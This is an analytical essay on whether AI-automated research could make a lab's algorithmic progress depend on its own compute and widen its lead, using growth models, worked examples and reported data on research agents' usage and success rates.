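# Automated AI research and each lab's own compute: how to judge whether algorithmic progress becomes internal and leads feed on themselves

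## What the claim says and what it takes to test it

AI developers can get better systems by using more compute (computing work, done on specialised chips) to train them, or by finding better methods for training and running them. Algorithmic progress is improvement in those methods, which lets a developer reach a given AI capability, or run a system that has it, with less compute. A new network design or a better way of filtering training data counts as algorithmic progress, but a larger training run with last year's methods does not, even if it produces a much better system.

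Until recently, human researchers did nearly all AI research, and their ideas spread when they published, changed employers or talked to friends at other companies. A method that one lab found in spring might be in use at several others by winter. AI systems now do part of the research. If they come to do most of it, a lab's algorithmic progress might depend mainly on how much compute it uses to run them, and fewer people would be able to take the results to other labs. A lab that was ahead could then use its better algorithms to do more research and extend its lead.

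People who study AI research disagree about nearly every part of that story. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts could not agree even on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. Their views went with different assumptions about how AI research works, and CSET warns that new data may therefore not settle the matter. So it makes sense to separate the assumptions before looking at any data.

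### What a lab does with its compute

Take an imaginary lab with 100 units of compute to spend in a year.

| Use | Units | What the lab gets for it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 | Revenue |
| Experiments | 42 | Trial runs that test research ideas |
| Running AI researchers | 12 | Ideas, code, analysis of results |
| Final training | 6 | The system that the lab puts to use |

The numbers are invented, though the small share for final training is consistent with an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). "Training compute" refers only to the last row. The 42 units are experiment compute, and the 12 units are research inference compute, where "inference" means running a system after its training. Here, "AI researcher" means an AI system that does research work, and "human researcher" means a person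 who does it.

The same chips can usually do any of these jobs, so chips used for one row are unavailable for the others. If the lab wants twice as many AI researchers and can't buy more chips, it has to take 12 units from other rows. If it takes them all from experiments, the experiment compute for each unit of research inference compute falls from 3.5 units to 1.25, leaving each AI researcher with much less to work with. The claim that progress depends on the lab's compute is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which row.

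The lab also needs a way to separate algorithmic progress from increased spending on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates a natural method with made-up numbers. A company trains its best system of 2025 with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and new methods. From how its old methods improved with scale, it estimates that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new system. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives an efficiency gain of a little over three. The tripling of training compute between 2025 and 2026 does not count toward this gain.

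### A common rate, or one for each lab

The simplest models of algorithmic progress wrongly assume that it benefits every developer equally. If methods become three times as efficient each year, every developer in such a model gets the factor of three, whether it employs two thousand human researchers or twenty. This assumption makes it easier to fit a trend to scattered data on many companies' systems. But one researcher who modelled progress as a function of time alone has since written, in a newsletter post for the research organisation Epoch AI, that the implied assumption of equal software quality at all labs is "clearly false".

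The opposite view is that each lab makes its own algorithmic progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models each firm as having its own algorithm quality and its own quantity of inference compute, and the product of the two is the firm's effective compute for inference. In the extreme case, rivals' discoveries have no effect on a lab's progress. If the lab stopped doing research, its algorithms would stop improving, whereas under the common rate they would keep pace with everyone else's.

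A real lab's algorithmic progress is partly internal and partly shared. Internal progress depends on the lab's own inputs and earlier results, while shared progress reaches the lab from outside, regardless of what the lab spends. Economists call these endogenous and exogenous. A lab's own share is the fraction of its algorithmic progress that comes from its own research. If a lab's algorithmic efficiency doubled four times over some period, and its own research accounted for one of those doublings, its own share was a quarter.

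A spillover is an idea found at one lab that speeds up progress at another without the second lab paying the full cost of finding it. Copying is seldom free, since the second lab may have to hire someone who knows the method or spend a month on experiments to get it working on its own systems. As long as that costs less than finding the idea did, some of the benefit has spilled over.

Labs made internal progress long before AI systems could help, because they had their own human researchers. The claim is that the share of a lab's progress that comes from its own research will rise, and that research inference compute will become the main factor determining that share.

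### Four premises

The claim needs all of these to be true:

1. AI systems do most of the research.
2. What they produce scales with the compute that a lab gives them.
3. Less of what they find reaches rivals.
4. The resulting advantage helps to produce the next one.

Each can fail while the other three hold, and the evidence on them comes from quite different places.

CSET uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, which would cover a tool that completes lines of code. The claim requires AI to do much more of the research than that. At present, AI agents write code and run experiments while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least equal to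 those of human researchers, without their help and at equal cost. They point out that even then, labs might go on employing people because of regulation or slowness to change.

If labs do hand over most of the work to AI, they could have far more researchers without a proportional increase in output. Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought Research, guesses in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the human researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the double digits, while a lab could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI system as good as they are. But a million researchers need not produce ten thousand times what a hundred do, because they may queue for the same experiments or duplicate each other's work.

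Elasticity is a precise way to state this. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If research output has an elasticity of 1 with respect to research inference compute, doubling that compute doubles the output. At 0.5, doubling it raises output by about 41 percent (2 to the power 0.5 is 1.41). At 0, the extra AI researchers add nothing. The elasticity would probably fall as AI researchers are added, because the first ones might take up most of the idle experiment compute.

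A thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* can help readers clarify their own view of the number. It involves a lab with the same total compute as a present one but far fewer researchers and much less time. Readers who think this lab would make much less algorithmic progress believe that research labour matters a lot even when compute is fixed, so they should expect a large number of fast AI researchers to speed up progress correspondingly. If they think it would do about as well, they should expect little gain from adding those AI researchers. This inference could fail, since an elasticity measured by taking researchers away may not hold when a lab adds a million of them, but it does help people keep their answers to the two questions consistent.

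The premise about rivals rests on a difference between AI and human researchers. AI models presumably won't leave a lab to start a competitor, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* observes. That closes one route for ideas to reach rivals, but a rival can still study a product on sale or read a paper. Two labs with similar AI researchers might also find the same idea in the same month. This isn't strictly a spillover, since nothing passed between the labs, but it erodes an advantage just as much.

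Algorithmic progress can also feed back into research. If new methods halve the compute that an AI researcher needs, the imaginary lab's 12 units can run as many AI researchers as 24 did before. Better methods may also make each AI researcher more capable. More slowly, a better product brings in revenue, which the lab can spend on chips. Even with all of these effects, progress may not speed up. If the easy ideas are found first, twice as many AI researchers may find only as much as the lab found the year before.

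### Internal progress, acceleration and a growing lead

Discussions of automated research often conflate progress that depends on a lab's own inputs, progress that speeds itself up, and a lead that grows.

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is higher at higher levels of efficiency, with outside inputs such as human labour and training compute held fixed. This requires a one percent rise in efficiency to increase the amount of new improvement per month by more than one percent. If the increase is exactly one percent, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and if it is less, growth slows. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues argue that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good thought in 1965 would "unquestionably"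 follow from a machine able to design better machines.

A lead can be measured in time or in capability. A time lead is the number of months a follower takes to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is the gap between the two labs' systems at a given moment. The two measures do not always change together.

Two hypothetical labs, Ash and Birch, learn nothing from each other, so all their progress is internal. Each does one unit of research a year, and Ash started a year earlier. A lab's algorithmic efficiency equals the total research it has done so far. Both labs train their systems with the same amount of compute, so the gap between the systems is the gap in efficiency.

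| Years since Birch started | Ash's efficiency | Birch's efficiency | Capability lead | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2× | 12 months |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5× | 12 months |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 1.2× | 12 months |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 1.1× | 12 months |

Progress can be wholly internal while the lead shrinks or passes to another lab. Ash keeps every idea to itself for a decade and nothing leaks, but its capability lead almost disappears because a one-year head start is a smaller share of ten years' work than of one year's. If Birch had done two units of research a year from the start, it would have caught up after twelve months and then gone ahead.

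Now suppose progress speeds itself up. Ash's efficiency doubles in the first year, then grows fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold in the next three, and Birch follows the same path a year behind. Over the four years, Ash's capability lead widens from 2× to 16×, while its time lead stays at twelve months. Whether Ash is "pulling away" depends on whether the lead is measured in capability or in time.

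A lead can also grow without any lab's progress accelerating. If Ash and Birch start level, and Ash, with more compute, triples its efficiency every year while Birch doubles its own, then after two years Ash is 2.25 times as efficient and about 14 months ahead. Even if all labs have equally good algorithms and improve them at the same rate, the one that increases its training compute fastest will pull ahead.

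### The order of the questions

A test of the claim has to take these questions roughly in order, since the later ones need numbers from the earlier.

1. What does a lab's algorithmic progress depend on? An equation with separate places for human researchers, AI researchers, experiments and earlier discoveries shows which quantities need measuring.
2. How much of the research do AI systems already do, and how much compute goes into running them?
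3. Which use of compute limits the research? If experiments do, more AI researchers will add little.
4. How much of a lab's progress is its own, and how much does the whole industry share?
5. How many ideas travel with people, and so might stop travelling if AI systems do the research?
6. How many travel without people, through papers, products and other routes that automation leaves open?
7. Given all that, does a lead grow, hold or shrink, in months and in capability?

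## Write down what a lab's algorithmic progress depends on

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 for how research effort turns into better technology, in order to explain economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues adapt it to AI, adding one input at a time. Human researchers are the only input in their simplest version, so it roughly describes a lab of a few years ago.

### Human researchers alone

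Let A be a lab's algorithmic efficiency, so that A doubles when new methods halve the training compute needed for a given capability. One simple measure is the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Algorithmic progress cut this compute 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Let L be the number of human researchers, and let Ȧ be the amount by which A rises in a year. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is

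Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of people working at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to make twice as much progress.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a lab with twice the efficiency adds twice as much each year, so efficiency grows by a steady percentage. At β = 1, a constant staff adds the same amount every year, however much it has already found. Ash and Birch, the two labs whose capability gap shrank over a decade, followed this equation with λ and β both equal to 1.

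Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β is above zero, growth slows as A rises unless the lab keeps adding researchers. The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and here it equals λ/β. An observer can estimate r from the growth rates of effort and efficiency. For example, r is 1 if both triple every year, and about 0.5 if effort triples while efficiency grows only 1.7-fold. This method works only while both grow steadily, so it may be misleading when AI starts to change how fast they grow.

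Cunningham and colleagues report that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of past progress in software and AI also found that discoveries alone do not sustain growth. A lab with a fixed human staff should therefore expect its growth rate to fall, however good its earlier work was.

For a single lab, the equation gives only internal progress. Shared progress also raises A, so a lab that gets most of its methods from outside can progress quickly even with a small L.

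### Adding experiments and AI researchers

A lab also needs compute for experiments, and it can now run AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues replace L with a broader quantity, research effort R, which combines three inputs:

- L, the human researchers
- E, the experiment compute
- N, the effective number of AI researchers

The equation becomes Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1−β), and the number of AI researchers is

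N = K × C^γ

K is research inference compute, so doubling it lets the lab run twice as many copies of the same AI system. C is the capability of that system. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how many extra copies would be equivalent to a given improvement in capability.

Cunningham and colleagues measure C with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They define C so that each additional point multiplies it by about 2.7. A system one point better is equivalent to 35 percent more AI researchers on the same chips if γ is 0.3, and 16 percent more if γ is 0.15. This range for γ comes from a 2023 Epoch AI study of how developers can trade training compute against inference compute, so it predates nearly all of the systems that labs now use for research.

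It is harder to say how much R rises with each input. Cunningham and colleagues use spending instead of choosing a formula for R, because nobody understands well how human and AI researchers differ or how much extra intelligence adds to research. The imaginary lab has 42 units of compute for experiments and 12 for AI researchers, and we can assume that its human researchers cost as much as 26 units.

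| Input | Cost | Share of research spending | Estimated elasticity of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute (E) | 42 | 52.5% | 0.525 |
| Human researchers (L) | 26 | 32.5% | 0.325 |
| Research inference compute (K) | 12 | 15% | 0.15 |

The last two columns match because a sensible lab moves money to wherever it buys the most research, until the last dollar buys the same amount in every use. At that point, one percent more experiment compute costs 3.5 times as much as one percent more research inference compute, since 42 is 3.5 times 12, so it must add 3.5 times as much research effort. If one percent more of every input gives one percent more effort, the elasticities add up to one, and each equals its input's share of spending. This assumption doesn't restrict the model, since λ already captures any tendency for extra effort to be less productive.

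On these numbers, doubling the AI researchers alone raises research effort by 11 percent, and doubling experiment compute alone raises it by 44 percent. These estimates are most reliable for small changes, because the elasticity probably falls as the lab adds AI researchers.

The method also assumes that the lab spends its money well. If it doesn't, its budget shows only what it believes each input is worth. When a lab can't buy as many chips as it wants, the purchase price understates the cost of using them for research. That cost should include what the chips could have earned by serving customers.

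### When AI replaces people

A better algorithm can give a lab better AI researchers, who then find more algorithms, but it does not give the lab more human researchers. Higher A raises C, higher C raises N, and higher N raises Ȧ. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

Replacing human researchers with AI also makes a lab more sensitive to its supply of chips, because a compute shortage then cuts the research workforce as well as experiments. In the equation, L disappears and every remaining input to R needs compute, so one percent less compute means one percent less research effort. Progress falls by less than one percent only because λ is below 1.

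Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that restrictions on chip exports would slow algorithmic progress. A commenter on the LessWrong post agreed, and guessed that with a fifth of the compute, a lab's algorithmic progress would be perhaps 2 times slower if it kept the same human researchers and perhaps 3.5 times slower if its research were fully automated.

Each elasticity is the logarithm of the slowdown divided by the logarithm of 5. The table also shows what each elasticity implies for a lab with three times a rival's compute.

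| Who does the research | Slowdown from 5× less compute | Elasticity | Pace of a lab with 3× the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 2× | 0.43 | 1.6× |
| AI researchers | 3.5× | 0.78 | 2.35× |

The commenter starts from a formula in which progress depends on the square root of compute and the square root of researchers' speed. Cutting compute by a factor of 5 therefore cuts progress by a factor of 2.2. Survey answers collected for *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, imply an exponent of 0.43 for compute rather than 0.5, so the same cut would reduce progress by a factor of 2.

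For the automated lab, the commenter also counts the loss of AI researchers. The cut leaves a fifth as many, each as fast and able as before. The number of researchers matters less than their speed, because people or AI systems working in parallel can't divide every problem between them. The commenter therefore halves the exponent on labour from 0.5 to 0.25. Adding the 0.5 for experiments gives 0.75, and 5 to the power 0.75 is about 3.3. The commenter raises this to 3.5, expecting experiments to matter more in an automated lab and a shortage of chips to slow the AI researchers somewhat.

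The square roots are assumptions, the survey answers are opinions, and the rounding is a guess about a kind of lab that nobody has observed, so none of this is a measurement. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, guesses in a comment on another LessWrong thread, *Archimedes's Shortform*, that AI companies would be about indifferent between making their staff 1.6 times faster and having twice the compute, though he finds 1.35 times plausible too. If the exponents on speed and compute add up to one, the compute exponent is about 0.40 with his first figure and 0.30 with his second. The first result is close to 0.43 and the second is somewhat lower, but both rest on another person's opinion rather than on data.

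If the forum estimate is roughly right, automation nearly doubles the elasticity of a lab's own progress with respect to its compute, bringing it to 0.78. More than half of that elasticity already exists with human researchers, because they need compute to run experiments. A lab with more chips would therefore have a research advantage even without automation.

### Cheaper inference runs more AI researchers

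So far K has meant a quantity of chips, but labs also find ways to get more work from each chip. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of algorithmic progress. They multiply K by inference efficiency, the amount of AI output per unit of compute, and call the product effective inference compute.

This adds another feedback loop. AI researchers make inference cheaper, so the lab can run more of them, who then work on inference again and on training methods. Together with the loop that runs through capability, this one could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

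OpenAI's July 2026 engineering post *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* gives an example. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, to rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on its chips. These rewrites and the model's other kernel improvements cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20 percent. Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a smaller system that guesses the next few words for the main model to check. That work made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

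Cutting the cost of inference by 20 percent lets the same money buy 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much. If the gain from the draft model is separate, multiplying the two gains gives about 1.44. OpenAI measured the savings on its service to customers, and they may be larger or smaller when the same model does research.

Suppose the imaginary lab gets the full factor of 1.25. Its 12 units now run as many AI researchers as 15 units did, but research effort rises by only 3.4 percent, because the elasticity is 0.15. If r is 1, the lab needs 25 percent more research effort to achieve the next 25 percent gain as quickly, and it gets about a seventh of that increase. At this share of spending, inference savings help research a little, and the feedback soon fades. If research inference compute were nearly the only input that mattered, the same saving would supply almost all the extra effort needed for the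 next gain.

OpenAI doesn't say how much its engineers would have saved without Sol. The gains from this kind of work are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels already use half of what the chips can do, an AI researcher can at most double their efficiency. When AI improves only one part of a system, the other parts come to account for most of the cost. Progress may then surge and stop, even if the feedback is strong while it lasts.

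An experiment by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives some evidence on whether buying more inference keeps producing discoveries. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which people compete to set records. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the inference loop is currently weak. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small problem, so it is limited evidence about a whole lab, but it agrees with the small gain in the worked example.

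### More AI researchers, or AI that can do more of the work

The formula N = K × C^γ implies that, with enough chips, a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

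Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, divides research into tasks instead. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and doing a task better counts as efficiency. The lab needs all of the tasks done, so progress on one only partly makes up for slowness on another.

Take a lab with 100 human researchers, and measure the output of its AI in equivalent researchers. With Tadepalli's main assumption about how well tasks can substitute for each other, the formula gives these totals:

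| Share of tasks that AI can do | AI labour (equivalent researchers) | Total research capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 272 |
| 50% | 400 | 345 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 591 |
| 67% or more | 200 | 300 |
| 80% or more | 400 | 500 |

With half of the tasks automated, the lab's total can't exceed 591 even with unlimited AI labour, because 100 people still have to do the other half. Making AI able to do every task doesn't help much either if there isn't enough AI labour. With AI labour worth 200 researchers, the total can't exceed 300, however many tasks the AI can do.

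Without more chips or people, progress can therefore speed itself up only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, similar to r, and both returns must exceed 1.

The calculation for efficiency compares how fast AI is getting cheaper to run with how fast labs are adding researchers. The main evidence on cost is that reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions became about 3.2 times cheaper each year, after removing the effect of better hardware. Pooling this with three other estimates, one of them much lower, gives about 2.5 times a year. Research staff grew by about 2.4 times a year. The return comes to 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

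Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes half the time. AI with a longer horizon can do more research tasks, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. After subtracting the part of the trend that comes from more training compute, the return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60 percent figure depends on how much research work consists of very long tasks, and the curve behind it is fitted to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour instead would lower the return to about 1.4.

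In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, both returns exceed 1 and the acceleration is self-sustaining. This figure is a share of plausible combinations of inputs, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove more of the uncertainty than learning all the other inputs together.

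Inference savings appear to add much more to research effort here than in the imaginary lab, mainly because Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute. When AI labour is the scarce input and does almost all the tasks, a 25 percent gain in efficiency adds close to 25 percent to research effort. In the imaginary lab, where experiments take over half of the research budget, the same gain added 3.4 percent. Tadepalli acknowledges the omission and calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so the 49 percent is best read as conditional on experiments not holding research back.

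### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine three quantities to judge whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration:

r × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from algorithmic efficiency) > 1

In the equation, ideas get harder to find as A rises, which slows growth. But better algorithms also make AI more capable, which raises research effort. Growth speeds up if the extra effort more than makes up for the harder ideas.

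Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the logarithm of training compute, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. With r at 1, the lab needs three times the research effort to make the next tripling arrive as quickly. The 7-point gain must therefore triple research effort to maintain the pace, and they put the threshold at about 15 percent more research effort per point.

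Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

The gain so far seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, 7 points raise research effort about 1.85 times instead of 3 times, and the next tripling takes longer than the last.

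Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It comes from a survey, and people's own productivity is only part of research effort. It also combines the effect of using AI more with the effect of using better AI. But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so a lab could be above the average now.

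The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and Cunningham and colleagues list its figure as 10 times a year. Using 10 instead of 3 raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point, so the rough 9 percent would be high enough. If research inputs have also grown faster than threefold, as they may have since labs began running AI researchers in large numbers, r falls and the threshold rises again.

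Another assumption is that better algorithms work equally well at any scale of training. Josephson and colleagues tested several known methods on a small language model and found that three of them together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. By contrast, they estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. If the biggest gains appear only in large training runs, a lab whose training compute stops growing will get less from new algorithms than the 6.5 figure would lead us to expect. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and could look for other methods if compute stopped growing.

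Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think its most uncertain relationship is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Spending gives another estimate of that relationship. In the model, each additional point of capability raises research effort by γ × S_K, where S_K is the share of research and development spending that goes to research inference compute. To reach 15 percent at γ = 0.3, S_K has to be about half. At γ = 0.15, it has to be the entire budget. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper. They depend on the 2023 estimates of γ, which combine two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

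The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the 9 percent figure. At γ = 0.3, that figure implies that research inference has averaged nearly 30 percent of research spending since early 2025. That seems high for a period that began when coding agents were new, though no lab publishes the share. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or better AI is worth more relative to extra copies than it was in 2023. In the second case, a lab would need a smaller share of spending to reach the threshold.

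### Faster researchers and faster progress

A lab whose researchers work four times as fast won't necessarily improve its algorithms four times as fast. METR separates evidence about what AI adds to research inputs from evidence about output, such as faster growth in measured capability. A survey of engineers is evidence about inputs. Output can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI researchers, such as a larger supply of chips.

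In the imaginary lab, human researchers account for 32.5 percent of research spending. If they become four times as fast at everything, research effort rises by about 57 percent (4^0.325 ≈ 1.57). If they become four times as fast only at writing code, which takes half of their time, they work 1.6 times as fast overall, and research effort rises by about 17 percent.

Even the 57 percent rise speeds up progress only temporarily. The lab finds ideas faster at first, but it also uses up the easier ones sooner, so its growth rate falls back toward the old one unless research effort keeps rising faster than before. With r at 1, its algorithms end up about 1.57 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. For a lab whose efficiency triples every year, that is a gain of about five months.

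## Measure how much research AI already does and what compute it uses

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each step. Suppose an agent spends a night testing 30 changes to a training method, and none of them helps. The lab's algorithms are no better, even though the agent has used a lot of compute and done work that might have taken a human researcher two weeks.

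A lab can therefore look highly automated on one measure and hardly automated on another.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Compute spent on running AI researchers | Whether they found anything |
| Share of the research work that AI does | Whether that work was what held up progress |
| Research results that AI gets | How much AI helps people to get theirs |

Labs themselves produce nearly all the figures for the first two. Outside researchers have mostly studied the third, with small tests.

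### What it costs to run the agents

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October these figures had risen to $2,400 and $23,000, according to the company's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

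The yearly figures below assume 250 working days and pay of $150 an hour, the rate at which METR valued the time of skilled contributors to NanoGPT. At that rate, 2,000 hours of work cost $300,000.

| Researcher | Inference per day | Inference per year | Multiple of $300,000 pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | $150,000 | 0.5× |
| 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | $1.75 million | 5.8× |
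| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | 2× |
| 90th percentile, October | $23,000 | $5.75 million | 19× |

OpenAI probably pays its researchers well over $300,000. If the median researcher costs $1 million a year, inference at October's rate comes to 60 percent of that. The yearly sums are also right only if spending stays at the level of the month used, but median spending rose fourfold in two months.

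OpenAI calculates these amounts at API prices, the list prices that outside customers pay to use its models in their own software. Those prices include a profit margin, so the chips and electricity cost OpenAI less. But if customers would have bought the same computing, the list price is roughly the revenue OpenAI gave up, which is the better measure of the research's cost when chips are scarce.

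The lab's total bill depends on the mean, which OpenAI doesn't give, but the two published figures set a minimum for it. In October, a tenth of the researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another four tenths used at least $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the mean was at least 0.1 × 23,000 + 0.4 × 2,400 = $3,260 a day, or about $815,000 a year. For August, the same calculation gives $940 a day, or $235,000 a year. The heaviest users account for most of both totals, so the median is a poor guide to what the lab spends.

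### From a bill to a share of the budget

How much a lab gains from extra AI researchers depends on what share of its research spending goes to them, and the inference bill alone isn't enough to calculate that share. Suppose each human researcher costs $1 million a year and the lab spends $1.6 million per researcher on experiments, about the same ratio as in the imaginary lab. Inference would then make up 8 percent of research spending at the August minimum and 24 percent at the October minimum, compared with 15 percent in the imaginary lab.

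If experiments cost $8 million per researcher, the October share falls to 8 percent, even though the inference bill is the same. OpenAI doesn't publish its experiment budget, so someone who knew exactly what it spends on agents could still be wrong about the share by a factor of three.

Growth figures are even harder to use. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but the statement didn't include the starting share. The share could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, so we can't tell from the growth figure whether agents now use a large part of the research compute. We can tell only that the share began at 1 percent or less, since it can't have ended above 100 percent.

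Other growth figures have the same problem. In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the median researcher's use of Codex, the company's coding agent, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Over the same period, use rose 32-fold in customer support and 27-fold in engineering. The larger increase doesn't show that support staff used Codex more than engineers did, since they probably started from a lower level.

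The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* mentions a 124-fold rise in the typical research employee's output since December. A median can grow this much because the typical person hardly used agents at the start. The lab's total may have grown much less if a few enthusiasts were already using them heavily. The figure also appears to be measured in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, and a large model needs more compute per token than a small one. So the compute used for the typical employee's output could have risen by more or less than 124-fold.

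### Agent hours are not research output

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

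OpenAI reported how long its agents ran, not how much research they produced. Its 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of combined running time, which many agents can build up at once (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). An agent that follows a bad idea for eight hours adds a full agent-workday, and so do four agents that each spend two hours on the same problem. Running time is easy to mistake for output, as in Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, which opens by saying that OpenAI's agents produce over three days of research output for each day its human researchers work.

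Counting hours can also understate agents' work, since an agent may finish in ten minutes something that would take a person all day. Tunguz, a technology investor, compares the agents to a second and third shift, and thinks the real question is when those shifts will produce more than the first. We can't answer that by counting hours, because hours don't measure output.

### How much of the work agents finish

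Success rates come closer to measuring work done. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of agents' tasks and estimate how long each would have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

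The rate varies greatly with the kind of work:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

An agent that succeeds at 46 percent of tasks can save less than 46 percent of the work, because a researcher has to check every attempt. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks that would each take three hours, or 300 hours in all. An agent tries every task first. The researcher checks each attempt for half an hour and then does the 54 failed tasks from scratch. That takes 50 + 162 = 212 hours, a saving of 29 percent. If each check takes more than 83 minutes, the researcher would be better off without the agent. At March's success rate, that limit was 41 minutes.

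This example assumes that failed attempts are worthless, which is probably too pessimistic. But checking the work takes time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

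Even a low success rate can be valuable when results are easy to check. The kernel rewrites that made GPT-5.6 cheaper to serve presumably belong to the last row of the table, where agents fail three times out of four. Engineers can quickly test whether a new kernel gives the right answer faster, so they can discard the failures and keep the rest.

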